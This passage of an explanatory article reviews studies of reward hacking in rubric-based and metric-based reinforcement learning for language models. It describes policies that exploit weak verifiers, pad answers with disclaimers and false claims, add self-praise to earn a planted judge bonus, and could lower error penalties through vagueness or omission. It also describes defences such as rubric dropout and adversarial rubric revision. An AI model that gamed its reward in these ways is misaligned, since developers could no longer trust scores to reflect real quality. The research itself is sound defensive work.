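The distortion was milder when a metric was used only to select training data. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 examples selected with xCOMET from a pool of 10 million. It scored higher than a model trained on random examples on most metrics, but slightly lower on BLEURT. Like data selection, reinforcement learning acts on the model rather than on each finished translation, but it repeats the selection thousands of times.

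Metrics also fail on kinds of text that are rare in their training data. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that metrics can still give high scores to fluent but irrelevant text. A policy under training may start to produce such text even if ordinary translation systems rarely do.

### Verifiers that give credit too easily

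Rubric training has a similar weakness in the verifier. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. They ran the training once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the answers against the same rubrics. The panel was not used in training, so a gap between its scores and the verifier's suggests that the verifier made mistakes.

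Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had just started to mark as satisfied by the policy. They counted a mark as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| Share of new credits that were wrong | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

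The weak verifier's reward kept climbing while the panel's levelled off, which suggests that the policy was learning to exploit the verifier. Chance errors would come and go without raising the total reward. The rising share of wrong credits doesn't prove exploitation by itself, because the share can also rise when the policy runs out of easy improvements. For example, if the verifier gives 10 wrong new credits in every period by chance and genuine new successes fall from 16 to 5, the wrong share rises from 38% to 67%.

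An outside test, HealthBench, agrees. Physicians wrote its rubrics, and another model, GPT-4.1, did the grading.

| Training step | HealthBench score, weak verifier | HealthBench score, strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak verifier, the policy lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200 through exploitation, but on this measure it still finished well above its starting point.

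A small difference in accuracy had a large effect during training, when GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B. On a separate set of ordinary answers, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 for agreement with medical experts and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, about the same as the panel members. A developer who looked only at those scores might have chosen GPT-4o-mini because it was cheaper.

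Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the verifier gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion. For example, if a criterion requires an answer to state that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because air pressure is lower, the verifier may give credit for the first half alone. In 35%, the verifier treated something unstated as if it were in the answer, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. The proportions were nearly the same for both verifiers and hardly changed during training. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might prevent some errors of the first kind, though the study didn't test this.

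Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, reached higher panel scores, but the share of new credits that were wrong still rose by about 25 percentage points with the weak verifier.

The panel is too expensive for routine use, so the researchers looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. A smaller gap means that what the policy writes without the rubric is closer to what it would write with it. In all four runs, this closeness peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak verifier, the training reward gave no such warning because it kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

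### A correct verifier with an incomplete rubric

The strong verifier reduced one kind of gaming, but it could only check what the rubrics contained. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy before and after training with the strong verifier. When the panel members judged with the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original policy on 78.4%. These are their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

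| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. To find out why, the researchers classified 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight. About half of all the weight was for specific statements, such as a particular fact about pregnancy, and most of the rest of that 90.2% was for lists of items, style and safety disclaimers. Only 8.6% was for avoiding something, with 3.6% for factual correctness and 5.0% for avoiding other faults, such as invented details.

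A criterion that requires a specific true statement checks only that statement, so an answer can satisfy it and still contain false ones. Suppose a rubric totals 100 points and has one criterion, worth 3.6, for containing no false statements. If a new paragraph satisfies a 5-point criterion but includes a false statement, the answer gains 5 points and loses 3.6, for a net gain of 1.4. The next false statement loses no points, because the answer has already failed the correctness criterion.

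The changes during training fit this account. The policy's success on criteria for including something rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The rise was largest for safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer (25.6% to 60.4%). Success on criteria for avoiding something fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. When the policy met more of the inclusion criteria for a given prompt, its answer tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The share of its claims that were false was essentially uncorrelated with meeting these criteria (−0.01). Much of the damage to accuracy may therefore have come from making more claims at a similar error rate.

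All of this evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, because they didn't retrain the policy with a different balance of criteria. The same policy's overall rating fell less on HealthBench's prompts, by only 0.24 points. Avoidance criteria have 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics, but the policy hadn't trained on those rubrics, so their balance can't explain its behaviour.

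The judges without the rubric weren't neutral either. Their instructions were to score an answer listing many items with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. Their scale for factual correctness counted errors, with 7 for none and 1 for five or more, so a longer answer with the same error rate got a lower mark. In effect, the study compared a reward for saying more with an evaluation that penalised each mistake. No people compared the answers, and some patients might prefer the longer version despite an extra error. Still, the steep fall in conciseness and relevance suggests that much of the added text was padding.

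### Planting a bias in the judge

It is hard to trace gaming to its cause when a judge has several unknown biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in June, therefore added a known one. One judge scored each answer against the rubric. A second checked for a single irrelevant feature and gave a bonus when it was present:

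training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if an answer had a certain feature and 0 if it didn't. The feature was a specific word, a blessing phrase, self-praise or a particular format. If a perfect answer has a rubric score of 1, a mediocre answer at 0.6 that earns the bonus gets 1.1 and beats a perfect answer that doesn't earn it. The researchers tried each feature with instruction-following and medical prompts, using a policy with 4 billion parameters.

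The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, while the rubric score stalled or fell. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction-following task and the special format in the medical task. The researchers suggest that these features were too rare in the policy's early answers for it to learn that they increased the reward.

Gaming began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It began earlier when the rewarded feature appeared in good answers during the first 60 steps, because ordinary training then reinforced the feature along with the quality. In the instruction-following task, the odds of using the rewarded word were slightly higher in good answers than in bad ones, and gaming began at step 116. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones, and gaming began at step 478. The pattern comes from only six runs, but it suggests that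 developers should worry most about biases towards features that often accompany quality, such as length and tidy formatting.

Training without a planted bias raised the medical test score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. A general test in which a judge compares whole answers was less sensitive. After the instruction-following runs, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 on this test and the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5, possibly because the judge was also biased toward self-praise.

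Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that a detailed rubric doesn't protect against gaming when the judge applying it also rewards something else. They chose the size of the bonus themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how large such biases are in real verifiers.

### Dropping criteria at random

Some criteria, such as "well organised", recur across thousands of prompts. A policy may meet this criterion on every prompt by opening each answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the answer says. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make such habits less rewarding by ignoring a random part of each rubric at every training step. They drop the same criteria for all answers to a prompt, so the scores remain comparable.

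Randomly dropping criteria doesn't change which answers the reward favours on average, but it makes the reward noisier for an answer whose lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. Suppose answer A beats its rivals on one criterion worth 5 points, and answer B beats them on five criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both have an average lead of 2.5 points. The variance of A's lead is 0.25 × 5² = 6.25, while B's is 0.25 × 5 × 1² = 1.25. Training should therefore make steadier progress towards answers that are better on many criteria. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

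They trained policies of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, then tested them on other benchmarks with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are the stronger judge's scores for the largest policy, which had 8 billion parameters:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
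| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the late decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The advantage lasted when training ran for two full passes through the data. But one of the smallest policies gained nothing from 50% dropout in medicine, and a 60% rate hurt the largest policy. Each setting had only one run, so small differences may be due to chance.

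The table also shows that stopping training at the right time would have helped more than dropout did. In both subjects, the best score without dropout was higher than the average score late in training with it. Dropout is most useful to developers who can't run frequent checks with a stronger judge, since it needs no extra verifier calls.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, which make randomly dropping criteria less effective. If a requirement appears in three criteria and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which improved the results further at every model size. Neither version can penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

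### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tackled missing criteria in *Rubric Armor* by having a language model write bad answers that meet every criterion in a rubric. In one of their examples, a rubric for a question about France's capital checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

The RubricArmor method repeats two steps for up to seven rounds. An attacker writes an answer that the verifier passes on every criterion, and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric until the bad answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other criteria still make sense. The process stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change.

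The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers with a known winner. Rubrics written straight from the prompt picked the winner 70.1% of the time, the best rival method 74.0% and RubricArmor 77.1%. Having the attacker write an actual answer seems to matter, because accuracy was only 71.7% when it just described possible defects, perhaps because some of those defects weren't real. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one benchmark, so most of the improvement came from more precise wording.

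Policies trained with these rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models. They also led on all the scores that adjust for length or style, which suggests that longer and more heavily formatted answers don't explain the gains. Yang and colleagues call this indirect evidence against reward hacking, but they didn't track the reward alongside an independent measure of quality over a long training run, as the dropout study did. The method finds only defects that the attacker can discover and the judge can recognise. A policy in training tries far more answers than seven rounds of attack do, so it may find defects that the attacker missed.

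### When a score can only go down

If rubrics reward too much content, a list of errors might seem to be the cure. But a severity-weighted error score such as MQM has the opposite weakness. Every statement in an answer can cost points, and none can earn any. On average,

expected penalty = number of claims × chance of an error per claim × points per error

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's claims contain a major error, and each major error deducts 5 points. In the last column, each claim also earns 0.5 points, assuming every claim is relevant to the question.

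| Answer | Expected major errors | Expected penalty | Expected score with a credit of 0.5 per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 claims | 1 | 5 | 10 − 5 = +5 |
| 5 claims | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 − 1.25 = +1.25 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the penalty alone, the empty answer scores best and the most informative one scores worst, but adding the credit reverses the order. Adding a claim raises the expected reward if its credit is larger than its expected penalty. With a credit of 0.5 and a penalty of 5, the policy should make a claim only if the chance of an error is below 10%. With no credit, it should never make one. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied are close to the other extreme, where an extra claim may raise the score and rarely lowers it by much.

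Leaving out claims sometimes improves a response. Suppose the 20 claims consist of 15 that are each 1% likely to be wrong and 5 that are each 17% likely to be wrong. Omitting the 5 doubtful claims cuts the expected penalty from 5 to 0.75, which most users would welcome. But the score also rewards the policy for omitting the 15 sound claims, since that is the only way to remove the remaining 0.75.

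The strength of this pressure to make fewer claims depends on whether the policy can learn to avoid errors in other ways. Assume that it starts by writing 20-claim and 5-claim answers equally often, and that each claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. About 36% of the long answers and 77% of the short ones will be free of errors. If training kept only the error-free answers, short answers would rise from 50% to 68% of the total. The shift could go further if the policy can't tell which of its claims are false, because it can then reduce its penalty mainly by making fewer claims.

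Dividing the penalty by length, as translation companies do, removes the advantage of short answers but rewards padding. An answer with 20 claims and one major error, worth 5 penalty points, has 0.25 points per claim. Adding 20 obviously true claims lowers this to 0.125 without correcting the error.

A policy could also lower its penalty by being vague. An annotator would find almost nothing to mark in "Many factors can affect this, so it may help to ask a specialist." The error list in Hosking and colleagues' chatbot experiment included refusals of reasonable requests, but annotators might not mark such a vague answer as a refusal. An assertive tone would also lower the penalty, since it made crowdworkers in the same experiment miss factual errors.

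### Why translators can't simply say less

In translation, the source text determines what the output must contain, so annotators can mark omissions. Leaving out a difficult passage therefore lowers the score, and an empty translation clearly fails.

Automatic metrics can also detect omissions. In their 2025 findings, Kocmi and colleagues cut human translations short and scored them with CometKiwi, a metric that compares a translation with its source. The average score fell from 0.55 for complete translations to 0.45 for the first three quarters, 0.38 for the first half and 0.32 for the first quarter.

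A system can still game MQM by omitting difficult text, because the penalty for an error doesn't depend on how much text it affects. Suppose a system would average 1.5 major errors when translating a hard clause, for a penalty of 7.5 points. If it drops the clause and the annotator marks a single major omission, the penalty is 5. Guidelines could fix this by scaling the penalty for an omission with the amount of missing content.

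Of the studies already described, the version of Ramos and colleagues' translation experiment that used standard MQM weights comes closest to testing a penalty-only reward. The system could have raised its reward by leaving text out, because missing text has no words to penalise. But its COMET score hardly changed, and widespread omissions would probably have lowered it. The incentive may have been too weak to matter in that run, or limits on how much each update could change the model may have kept it from learning to omit text.

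Open-ended questions have no source text to compare with the answer. A reasonable answer to someone asking how to prepare for a job interview could include three tips or thirty, and two annotators may disagree about which missing tip counts as an error. In Tamber and colleagues' privacy study, annotators agreed far less on what a message had left out than on what it shouldn't have included.

Criteria that require specific content are one way to fill this gap, because each defines an omission error in advance. Summaries and answers based on supplied documents fall between translation and open questions, because annotators can at least check them against a text. In Wu and colleagues' experiment on such a task, removing the completeness reward made answers slightly shorter and less complete. The experiment didn't test penalties alone, though, because the other rewards still gave points for good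 sentences.

The rubric studies also don't settle whether penalizing errors would make a chatbot say less. In Mahmoud and colleagues' data, success on the criteria for avoiding faults was uncorrelated with length (−0.005), but those criteria had less than a tenth of the weight in training. The researchers name targeted negative criteria and new weights as next steps. None of the experiments described here trained a chatbot on an MQM-style penalty for open-ended answers, so the prediction that it would say less is based only on how the penalty is calculated. A direct test would train two policies on the same error marks, also reward one for useful content, and count the correct claims, vague answers and refusals that each produces.
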